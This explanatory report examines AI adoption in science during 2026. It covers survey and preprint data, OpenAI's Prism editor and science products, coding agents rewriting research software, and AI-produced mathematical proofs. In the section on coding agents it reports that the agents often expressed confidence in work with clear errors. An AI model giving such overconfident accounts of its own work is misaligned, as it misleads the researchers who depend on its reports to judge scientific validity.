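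Liao and colleagues also found that scientists who were exploring possible directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Both uses go beyond secretarial help and resemble how programmers worked with AI in 2025.

Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for a clarification, a check or a revision. They did so more often when a request called for greater expertise. The requests without a follow-up are hard to interpret, because some scientists will have been satisfied with the answer, some will have checked it elsewhere, and others will have given up and done the job themselves.

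### Mathematics from April to November

Mathematicians left the best record of AI use in 2026. They post most of their work as preprints, and because a proof is written out in full, an author can say exactly which lemma an AI proved. A chemist would find it harder to say how much an AI contributed to an experiment.

Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, reported for Epoch AI that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. According to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, AI models read the full text of every preprint that mentions AI and sort the acknowledgments by type. In August, 6% of all mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, and the other 19% that acknowledged AI described more limited help.

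For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened every new submission in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September. Of the 152 papers, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and eight reported using it only for tasks such as language, typesetting or figures. Six stated that no AI was used, and 85 had no statement about AI use. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reported that about half of new mathematics papers were disclosing AI contributions by late November.

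| When in 2026 | Counted by | Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Abrishami | Mathematics preprints on arXiv | 4% |
| August | Abrishami | Mathematics preprints on arXiv | 25% |
| 14–18 September | De Bie | 152 preprints in two fields | 40% |
| Late November | Quanta Magazine | New mathematics papers | About half |

These four numbers do not form a single series. De Bie looked at one week in two fields, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about eight points even if the week was typical. The week may not have been typical, because mathematicians were still absorbing major news about AI and the Navier–Stokes problem from the week before. De Bie also read the statements himself, whereas Epoch AI used models to find and classify them. The safest comparison is between April and August, which Epoch AI measured in the same way.

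Epoch AI's figure for mathematical use, 6%, is lower than De Bie's 35% because it counts only substantial contributions by AI, while De Bie included any use of AI for the mathematics. An author who asked an AI to check a proof and found one slip could easily fall within De Bie's 35% but not Epoch AI's 6%.

Part of the rise must come from researchers disclosing their AI use more often. De Bie emailed all these papers' authors to ask for a statement, and in several of the 33 replies he had received, they promised to add one. Springer told the editors of a journal he serves that it would require AI statements for new submissions by the end of the year. But more papers credited AI with a substantial contribution in August than had acknowledged it for any purpose in April. More disclosure alone is very unlikely to explain that change in four months, so AI use probably increased a lot too.

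AI was used for between 40% and 96% of the papers in De Bie's sample, depending on how many of the papers with no statement about AI use involved it. De Bie thinks his count underestimates mathematical use. Some of his correspondents were happy to talk about AI, and one said it had found a link they had missed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Others refused to name the model they had used.

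### Other fields

Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* (2026) reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using an LLM. Slightly more acknowledged specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which biologists have had for longer. Since authors have good reason to name a specialized tool in their methods but often leave out a chatbot, LLMs were probably already used more than specialized tools.

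In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) discusses a preprint which estimates that over half of recent astronomy papers had help from an LLM and that only a tiny fraction of these declared it. The estimate is based on an excess of certain words. The preprint acknowledges that the main difficulty is converting this excess into a percentage of papers, which requires knowing how common those words would be if ChatGPT had never existed. Nobody has been able to observe this since November 2022, so every such estimate depends on a statistical model of word use without LLMs.

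telescoper, who edits a journal, objects that scientific language was changing long before LLMs and suggests running the same analysis on papers from 2006 to 2015 as a control. This is a sensible request. Still, unslop's data suggest that gradual change can't explain most of the effect. It set its detector so that 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT would count as machine-written, then scored 12,750 arXiv papers in ten groups of fields. The share began to climb within months of ChatGPT's release and reached about a third of new papers. A company that sells a detector has an interest in finding plenty to detect, but slow drift in vocabulary would not start so abruptly.

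Economists show a similar pattern. Goldsmith-Pinkham (*AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, 2026) estimates that 25 to 50% of working papers contained AI writing by the summer of 2026, and thinks this share is probably a proxy for overall AI use. That may be fair for economists, who spend much of their time writing and coding, but it would be a poor assumption for a field in which most of the work happens in a laboratory.

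LLM use had differed between countries and fields from the start. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and found that LLMs had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science but no more than 9% in mathematics. This slow uptake in mathematics makes the field's quick adoption of AI for proofs more striking. Use was higher in countries with fewer English speakers, according to Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?*, which again suggests that help with English was the first widespread use of LLMs in science.

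Discussions of adoption sometimes cite a very different number, the share of research output that is related to AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that this share was between 5.8 and 8.8% in 2025, depending on the field, after the number of such papers in the natural sciences rose 26%. The count includes a climate study built on machine learning but misses a geologist who asked Claude to debug a script, so it is weak evidence about Weil's forecast.

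### Researchers who did without AI

About a third of the faculty in the CSTEPS survey used generative AI in neither teaching nor research. Of those who did use it, 84% intended to continue.

The fullest account of why some researchers did not use AI is from 2024. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* lists three common criticisms: the output was not good enough for specialized research, the technology harmed society and the environment, and it endangered research ethics and the integrity of the scholarly record. Critics and supporters mostly agreed that adoption was inevitable.

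The first criticism is much weaker now, at least in mathematics, because models can contribute to proofs. Better models don't address the other two criticisms and may make them more pressing. In August 2026 students at the California Institute of Technology announced a contest in which teams would use AI to attack open problems. Thousands of people soon signed an open letter against it, fearing a flood of worthless papers and expecting AI companies to take credit for students' work. One organizer told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that two thousand mathematicians had signed the letter and two thousand people had applied to take part or to judge. The letter suggests that some mathematicians who are slow to adopt AI are holding back on principle, although signing it doesn't mean abstaining from AI.

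### Applying the adoption test

Google's survey suggests that the share of scientists using AI heavily every day was close to the test's threshold of one half, and probably somewhat below it, after allowing for specialized models, prose polishing and enthusiastic respondents.

The use of agents is harder to judge. Nobody has shown that weekly use reached the required quarter of researchers across science. Early in the year, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists about coding agents, as the first stage of a larger study that includes a randomized experiment with Claude Code. Because these researchers analyze data for a living, their use of agents would be a poor guide to use among chemists or field biologists.

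Mathematics most clearly meets the requirement for change within the year. Disclosed AI use in the field rose from 4% to 25% in four months and to roughly half by late November, at least as fast as adoption in programming in 2025. But disclosing AI use in one paper is a weaker sign of adoption than using it daily. In biomedicine, the best-documented change was in writing, and it came too early to count. Mathematics therefore probably passes the adoption test, while the rest of science is near the threshold, with too little evidence to say which side it is on.

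### Applying the share-of-work test

To match its role in software in 2025, AI would have to do about a third of the core work in ordinary research. Mathematics was still far from that in August. If AI did all the mathematics in the 6% of that month's preprints that credited it with a substantial contribution, and a tenth of the mathematics in another 19% that acknowledged AI, it would have done about 8% of the field's work.

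For AI to have done a third of the mathematics in De Bie's mid-September sample, it would have needed to do about 95% of the mathematics in each paper that reported using it for mathematics. By late November, about half of papers disclosed a contribution from AI, so two thirds of the mathematics in each of those papers would have been enough. That is still far more than most acknowledgments described in August, but it is no longer absurd. Undisclosed use would lower the threshold, and papers that mention AI only for typesetting would raise it. So mathematics probably fell short of the test for 2026 as a whole, but came much closer by the end of the year.

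Other fields were further from meeting the test, which covers experiments, analysis and interpretation. It doesn't count reading papers and drafting manuscripts, which take up a large part of a scientist's week, though AI may well have done a third of that work for some people. The scientists in Google's survey had more hypotheses than they could test, as one would expect if AI had done much of the work of coming up with hypotheses but little of the testing.

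## Research tools built on AI and the end of OpenAI's science team

Weil believed software engineering changed so quickly in 2025 partly because companies put AI into the programs engineers already used. Something similar happened in science in 2026, but only for work done on a computer, and mostly through general assistants and coding agents. Prism, the editor Weil launched to help bring about that change, will close on 1 January 2027, a little over eleven months after its release.

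### What Prism did

Prism is an online editor for papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system that turns typed text and commands into a formatted PDF. OpenAI acquired an editor called Crixet and developed it into Prism.

In Prism, GPT-5.2 could read a whole paper, including its equations, figures and references, and change the text directly. Without such a tool, a physicist who wants help with a paragraph has to copy it into ChatGPT, explain the notation, copy the new version back and compile the document to see whether it still works. GPT-5.2 could also search arXiv for related work and revise the paper to take account of it. It could turn a photograph of a whiteboard equation into LaTeX, which saved authors from retyping it. OpenAI's product page for Prism lists citation search through Zotero, a popular reference manager.

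At first, authors had to analyze their data elsewhere and bring the figures into Prism. On 4 March, OpenAI added Codex to the editor. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's Prism update adds Codex CLI for end-to-end research automation* (2026), users could then run code, analyze data and generate figures without leaving Prism. Prism could also repeatedly compile a document, inspect the result and revise it.

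OpenAI hoped that Prism would do for science what coding agents had done for programming, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases Prism, a Claude Code-like app for scientific research*. The parallel was always doubtful, because code is the programmer's product, while a paper only reports what a scientist has found. A coding agent can also run tests to check whether a program works, but compiling a LaTeX document shows only that its equations display properly, not whether they are true. Prism also had little to offer the many biologists and medical researchers who write in Word.

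Prism also didn't quite fit Weil's explanation of what had worked in software, because it was a new editor and not an addition to one that scientists already used. Moving a paper was easy enough. HKUST Library's *Prism*, a guide from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, explains how to export a project from another LaTeX editor as a zip file and import it. But scientists would have had to persuade their collaborators to move too. That didn't necessarily rule out success, since programmers also had to change editors to use Cursor, and plenty of them did.

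### Why OpenAI broke up the team

Weil left OpenAI on 17 April, less than three months after making his forecast, and later started a company called Warp Sciences. He wrote that OpenAI for Science was "being decentralized into other research teams." According to WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*, OpenAI spread the staff across its product, research and infrastructure teams. It moved Prism's team of roughly ten people under Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, and planned to build Prism's functions into the Codex desktop app.

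An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the changes would help unify the company's business and product strategy. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI explained the changes slightly differently, saying that science work would now be part of the groups responsible for models, products and infrastructure.

Journalists saw the move as part of a wider retreat from side projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Bill Peebles, who led OpenAI's video app Sora, announced his departure on the same day. OpenAI had shut Sora down the month before, and Quartz cites an estimate that the app had been using about $1 million of computing a day. Quartz connects the cuts to a possible stock market listing. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* instead emphasizes OpenAI's effort to regain ground from Anthropic by concentrating on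 coding and business customers.

All these explanations could be true at once, and none implies that OpenAI had given up on science. On the day Weil left, it announced GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for biologists. In July it said it would spend more than $250 million through 2027 to support outside research, and in November it started a science blog and widened free access for academics, according to OpenAI's *Science* news page.

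The break-up is therefore weak evidence against Weil's forecast. It is stronger evidence about Prism, which OpenAI evidently no longer thought worth running as a separate product. WIRED doesn't report how many people used the editor, so it's hard to tell whether scientists had rejected it or OpenAI hadn't given it enough time.

### What became of Prism's functions

OpenAI kept Prism running while it worked on the replacement. In a May post on the company's forum, *Prism-style LaTeX/scientific writing workflow is painful in Codex CLI*, a Linux user complained that the command-line version of Codex could edit LaTeX files but lacked Prism's live PDF preview, help with equations and easy way of finding errors. The user understood that these features would come to the Codex desktop app, but it didn't run on Linux, which many people in scientific computing use. This was one person's complaint,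 and ChatGPT had drafted the list of missing features, but it gives a fair idea of what authors stood to lose.

In July the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese article on the history of Codex. That month OpenAI listed LaTeX and Zotero among the tools that worked with ChatGPT and Codex, so at least some of what Prism did was available there. In November OpenAI set Prism's closing date and published a guide for moving to Codex. It will delete Prism's data after the closure, so users must export their papers before then, according to 窓の杜's *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026), a Japanese news report.

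### Products for scientists

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's model for biochemistry, genomics and drug discovery. A biologist studying a gene often has to look it up in several databases, each with its own format, and combine the results by hand. In June OpenAI released plugins that connected Codex to more than 50 scientific databases, so that an agent could do this instead. According to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026), the upgraded GPT-Rosalind needed 31% fewer tokens (the small units of text that an LLM processes) than GPT-5.5 for genomics tasks, which lowers the cost of the work but doesn't necessarily improve the results.

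In August OpenAI added Rosalind Workbench, an environment within ChatGPT for viewing molecules and aligning DNA or protein sequences to find where they match. Each result includes a record of where it came from, which should make checking easier. Torres (2026) objects in *No. 024*, a newsletter about AI in research, that the whole system runs within one company's closed software.

Many biologists could not have used GPT-Rosalind for most of the year. It remained a research preview until 11 September, when OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026). Sponsored access for university labs followed on 15 October (OpenAI, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Because GPT-Rosalind reached many academic labs so late, it is unlikely to have changed how biologists worked in 2026.

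Google announced its own product line, Gemini for Science, in May. It includes Science Skills, which prepare an agent for particular research tasks, and Co-Scientist, which helps researchers review the literature and develop hypotheses. Torres says Google released Co-Scientist in August.

Anthropic launched Claude Science on 30 June. Torres reports that two months later the company offered up to 10,000 heads of nonprofit research labs free standard accounts, or better ones for $15 a month. The offer included Claude Science, Claude Code and connections to PubMed, the biology preprint server bioRxiv and ChEMBL, a database of molecules with drug-like properties. Scientists in industry were not eligible.

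By September, all three leading American AI companies had products for scientists. Torres points out that none of the product pages mentions a risk of using LLMs to edit papers. In research by Abdulhai and White, edits meant only to correct grammar increased the number of essays that took a neutral position by nearly 70%. If the same happens with scientific papers, an author who asks for a light proofread could end up with a weaker or different claim.

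### Coding agents in the research itself

Many scientists also used the same coding agents that programmers use. OpenAI reported in July that researchers tended to use ChatGPT for exploring ideas, learning and communicating results, and Codex for writing code and analyzing data. A biologist can give an agent a folder of measurements and ask for a statistical test and a plot. The agent writes the program, runs it and fixes the errors, but the biologist still has to decide whether it was the right test.

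*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes eight projects in which researchers used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software, mainly in biology. Five teams used Codex alone and three combined it with Claude Code. One group rewrote STAR, a program that works out where in the genome a fragment of RNA came from. Many labs depend on STAR, but nobody was actively maintaining its more than 20,000 lines of code. On 10,000 fragments of yeast RNA, the new version matched the original in more than 99.8% of cases.

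Another team replaced 15 quality-control programs with one that reads the data only once. On a large dataset, this cut the running time from more than 15 hours to under 15 minutes. A biologist who spent six months collecting samples would still finish the project only slightly sooner.

People spent most of their effort checking the agents' work. In seven of the eight projects, they chose the test data, set the standard for success and investigated discrepancies. The agents could not reliably judge whether their own work was scientifically valid. OpenAI's summary of the projects, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), notes that the agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors. The most successful teams had a definite reference to compare the output with, such as the results of the old program. Such a reference is often available for software but usually not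 for a new scientific question.

The lead authors work at OpenAI, the teams reported their own results, and Li and colleagues did not try to reproduce all of them. More persuasively, the maintainers of two of the original software projects, MHCflurry and cyvcf2, accepted the agents' changes, which suggests they considered the code good enough to maintain themselves.

### What scientists mostly used

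The published numbers don't allow a direct comparison between science products and general ones. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, and Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 40 million by October, according to 机器之心, but these figures include users who aren't scientists. Anthropic's 10,000 places are an upper limit on the number of people who took them. OpenAI's July count of people using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics repeated its January figure, so it can't be used to measure growth between those months.

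The best count of scientists using AI comes from OpenAI's free academic plan, which had attracted 20,000 researchers in 33 countries by mid-November, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI then announced it would expand the plan to 200,000 researchers. That would be about 2.5% of the world's scientists by the UNESCO estimate, and many others use AI without the plan. Members get ChatGPT and Codex, which are general products, but can add more than 75 "skills" for life sciences tasks.

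In the study of this plan by Liao and colleagues, most messages were about reading and writing. But the 251 scientists who answered its survey thought AI saved them the most time in coding, which they estimated would take nearly three times as long without it. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese report on the study, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who said that people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. METR's first trial supports his claim, so the threefold estimate is better evidence of where scientists find AI useful than of how much time it saves them.

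Long tasks were still unusual. In the month to 20 July, nearly 7% of requests from researchers in the top 20% of AI use in their field were for work that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% of requests from everyone else.

The companies' decisions also suggest that general agents were becoming more popular than specialized science products. OpenAI added Codex to Prism in March, then decided in April to move Prism into Codex. It connected GPT-Rosalind to biology databases through Codex, and Anthropic sold Claude Science together with Claude Code. Scientists probably relied mainly on general assistants for reading and writing and on coding agents for analysis, and used the science products much less.

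This partly supports Weil. The tools that had changed programming moved into science almost unchanged, and connections to databases and reference managers removed some of the copying he complained about. But writing analysis code counts for little in the share-of-work test, and there is no sign that any of the new science products spread among researchers in 2026 as quickly as Claude Code did among programmers the year before.

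### Work that AI tools could not reach

A coding agent can work on nearly everything a programmer works on, because it's all on the computer, but some scientists work on physical things such as rats, fusion targets and cultures of cancer cells. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories or outdoors, most of them at their workplaces. Five used AI every day and eight used it for programming and debugging, but for most of them it had little to do with their physical work.

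Some of the obstacles were practical. One fusion lab banned phones, laptops and even paper notebooks from its clean room to avoid contamination. A neuroscientist had to keep phones and laptops out of the experiment room because their signals could interfere with the electrodes. A biochemist whose gloves were often covered in reagents followed instructions on laminated paper, which could be sprayed clean at the end of the day.

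Mistakes were also much harder to recover from than in programming, where people can usually undo what an agent gets wrong. The neuroscientist spent about six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the devices to implant in them, and the surgery took at least eight hours. If bad advice from an AI killed the rat, all of this work would be lost, so saving a few minutes was hardly worth the risk. A fusion scientist might get only ten chances at a measurement, with no way to repeat one that went wrong.

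Scientists also depend on unwritten skills, such as knowing by feel whether a tiny fuel capsule is sitting correctly in tweezers. An LLM can't learn these skills from text. Robotic arms can already do some routine jobs, such as measuring out liquids, but Hou and colleagues describe them as too expensive and inflexible for most academic labs. Weil's plan for robotic labs would have to overcome both problems before it could help ordinary researchers.

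AI was of some use away from the desk, giving advice to scientists who then did the work themselves. A primate researcher in the Republic of Congo asked ChatGPT's voice assistant which blade to use for cutting acrylic while building an experiment, and a psychologist used ChatGPT to diagnose a faulty graphics card that nearly led to the loss of a day of appointments with study participants.

The twelve people interviewed are too few to represent all of science, and most were early in their careers. The interviews almost certainly took place in 2025, before the products described above existed. Better models since then may have made scientists more willing to trust AI's advice about a difficult procedure, but taking a laptop into a clean room is no easier than before.

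## Results in mathematics and theoretical computer science

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 went far beyond what Weil had predicted. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro solved an Erdős problem more or less by itself, but Tao estimated that nearly all the open ones were still too hard for AI without much human help. By December, AI had settled several of the most famous questions in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. AI companies produced most of these results, often with models that nobody outside those companies could use. Weil's forecast was about working scientists, so the famous proofs support it less than one might expect.

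### From January to December

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, shows roughly what AI could do before 2026. An LLM writes programs that search for solutions, then improves the best programs. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried the system on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

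In February, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research as a challenge called First Proof. They had already answered all ten but kept the answers encrypted for about a week so that no model could have seen them. When they gave the best public models one attempt at each question, the models struggled with many of them. OpenAI thought that an unreleased model had probably got at least five right. Most of the experts who judged the answers from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia thought it had solved six. The questions concerned intermediate results of the kind that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem, and none was famous.

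AI began solving harder problems in the spring. According to a timeline on Lean's website, OpenAI used GPT-5.5 in April to find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network can get before certain patterns must appear in it. In May, George Tsoukalas and colleagues presented an agent that uses an LLM to propose arguments and checks each step in Lean. It solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). The same month, OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture.

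In July Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). The conjecture concerns maps that move points using only addition and multiplication of their coordinates. Near each point, such a map stretches or shrinks volume by some factor. The conjecture is that if this factor is the same everywhere and not zero, another map of the same kind can undo the first. The counterexample shows this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas, but Tao, who wrote an explanation of it, thought a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

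OpenAI published ten more results on 1 August, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of Erdős problems. The company then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released hundreds of results in October.

In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, using an Anthropic model that was not public. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that for most random inputs, which have no helpful pattern, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean has checked the proof, and human experts have understood it, according to Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis.

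The latest big result came on 4 December, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar, the model's six papers construct "exotic" spheres. Each can be matched point by point with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing, but not smoothly, because any such matching has creases or corners. The main result has a Lean proof. The original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003, is a different question.

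| Date in 2026 | Result | Who obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| January | An Erdős problem solved | Users of GPT-5.2 Pro, a public model |
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture disproved | OpenAI, with an unreleased model |
| July | Jacobian conjecture disproved in three or more dimensions | Alpöge, with Claude Fable 5 |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem solved | OpenAI, with an unreleased model |
| 6 October | Hundreds of results released together | OpenAI |
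| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture proved | Physical Superintelligence, with an unreleased Anthropic model |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Alpöge, with Claude |
| 20 November | Stronger Navier–Stokes result announced | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved | OpenAI, with an unreleased model |

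### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős studied how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better arrangement and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than his.

Erdős also used a grid, but he rescaled it. In a grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four neighbors at distance 1. They have 12 at distance 5, because 25 can be written as either 5² + 0² or 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 gives most points 12 neighbors at distance 1. Other distances give still more, but the number grows slowly. For n points, the total number of pairs at distance 1 is about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős believed that this would be true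 of every arrangement.

OpenAI's model proved him wrong. It showed that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for arbitrarily large n. OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May.

Nine mathematicians explained the argument and simplified it in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new construction replaces these with numbers from larger systems called number fields. In the fields used here, each number corresponds to a list of f ordinary complex numbers, so it behaves like a point in a grid with many more dimensions. The proof then works as follows:

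1. Find many numbers in the field whose f coordinates all have size exactly 1. Adding one of them to a grid point moves every coordinate by one unit.
2. Take the grid points within a limited region and keep only one coordinate of each. This gives a set of points on a flat surface. Two of them are one unit apart whenever the original grid points differed by one of the numbers from step 1.
3. Let f grow. The number of points is at most A^f, and the number of pairs is at least about B^f. If B is larger than A, the pairs outnumber the points by a fixed power, which is what Erdős thought impossible.

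The difficulty is making B larger than A. This requires a sequence of fields whose grids don't become too sparse as f grows, and algebraic number theorists have known since the 1960s that such fields exist. It also requires many numbers for step 1. These come from a prime that splits into many factors in every field of the sequence, because the factors can be combined in exponentially many ways. The new idea was to let the fields grow without limit, whereas Erdős's construction stays inside one field.

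The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, which is barely above 1 but enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, raised it to 1.014.

OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős problems as a test. It was a general reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added program to guide its search. Alon and colleagues report that it produced the mathematics of the proof "in one shot," after which people used Codex to improve the exposition. OpenAI did not disclose the cost.

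The nine mathematicians checked the proof by reading it, as referees would. They found it more complicated than necessary, for example because it used many primes where one is enough. They also traced most of its ingredients to earlier work by number theorists. The proof was clearly a more ambitious application of one field's tools to another than the AI attempts OpenAI had described as modest in January.

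Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the counterexample the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself," according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). But several of the experts OpenAI consulted told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that a proof would have been far richer. Most people who worked on the problem believed Erdős was right, and few would have spent months on a tedious construction with no sign that it would succeed. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, said that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without being overwhelmed. This suggests that AI's advantage was partly persistence rather than deeper understanding.

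### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as air, water and blood. They treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. Engineers have used them for generations, but nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach unlimited speed somewhere within a finite time. Mathematicians call this breakdown a singularity or a blowup. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, makes a blowup harder to produce because it smooths out the motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

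There are four official ways to solve the problem. Statements A and B say the motion always stays smooth, while C and D say it can break down. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

In the solution, the fluid starts at rest and an outside force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches "like spaghetti," shrinking and speeding up while its energy remains finite. The force has to remain smooth throughout, because an infinitely strong force could trivially produce infinite speed. This requirement makes the proof difficult, since the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity become enormous near the singularity and have to cancel almost exactly to leave a smooth force. The proof does not settle whether a fluid could blow up with no outside force, and it has no immediate practical use, since real fluids consist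 of molecules.

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It gave all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones to groups of agents running an unreleased model that was still in training. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. In roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents found a solution to these equations that blows up without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.

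The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens, and the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages. Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

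People contributed in important ways by assigning the four statements to different groups, noticing that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, and using Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. But OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the agents seem to have done nearly all the mathematics during those 88 hours.

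Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They had spent years developing a way to build a singularity from infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each well behaved. By 2023 they had made a version of the Euler equations blow up, but adding up the layers also produced a rough force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta reported that OpenAI appeared to have overcome this last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

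The rumor that prompted OpenAI was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had been working on the same questions with several companies' models. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. They published it hours before OpenAI's announcement, along with results on two related equations, according to The Next Web. Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from work the pair had done with its models. OpenAI denied seeing any of it but could not rule out that anonymized data from their use had helped improve the models. On 20 November the pair announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. It received little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

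### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which become rarer among larger numbers but follow no simple pattern. Mathematicians have long had a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the formula is about as accurate as it could be. If the number of primes below some limit has 20 digits, the formula should get roughly the first ten right.

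Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function takes a complex number as input, and its zeros determine how far the count of primes strays from the formula that approximates it. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros except some well-understood ones that don't matter here lie on the line where the real part of the input is ½, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A zero off that line would mean larger errors in the formula.

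Hardly anybody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. In August an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a related question about the distribution of primes, but Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Professional forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

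The proof took Alpöge and Claude less than six weeks. By his own account, Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Part of the argument is in an area where he says he has little mastery, and he announced the proof before he fully understood it. The method also proves a generalized version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

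An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into three parts. The hard part shows that a weighted count of primes cannot rise too far above its expected value anywhere in certain long ranges of numbers. More familiar analysis then shows that if the zeta function had a zero to the right of the critical line, the count would exceed this limit somewhere in those ranges. Finally, the zeros are symmetric about the line, so ruling out zeros to the right also rules them out to the left.

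The strangest step, in the hard part of the proof, uses theta lifts, which carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Mathematicians would normally use a few, but for primes up to x, the proof chains together about √x of them, a number that grows without limit as x does. Alpöge, who says Claude suggested this, expected it to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs."

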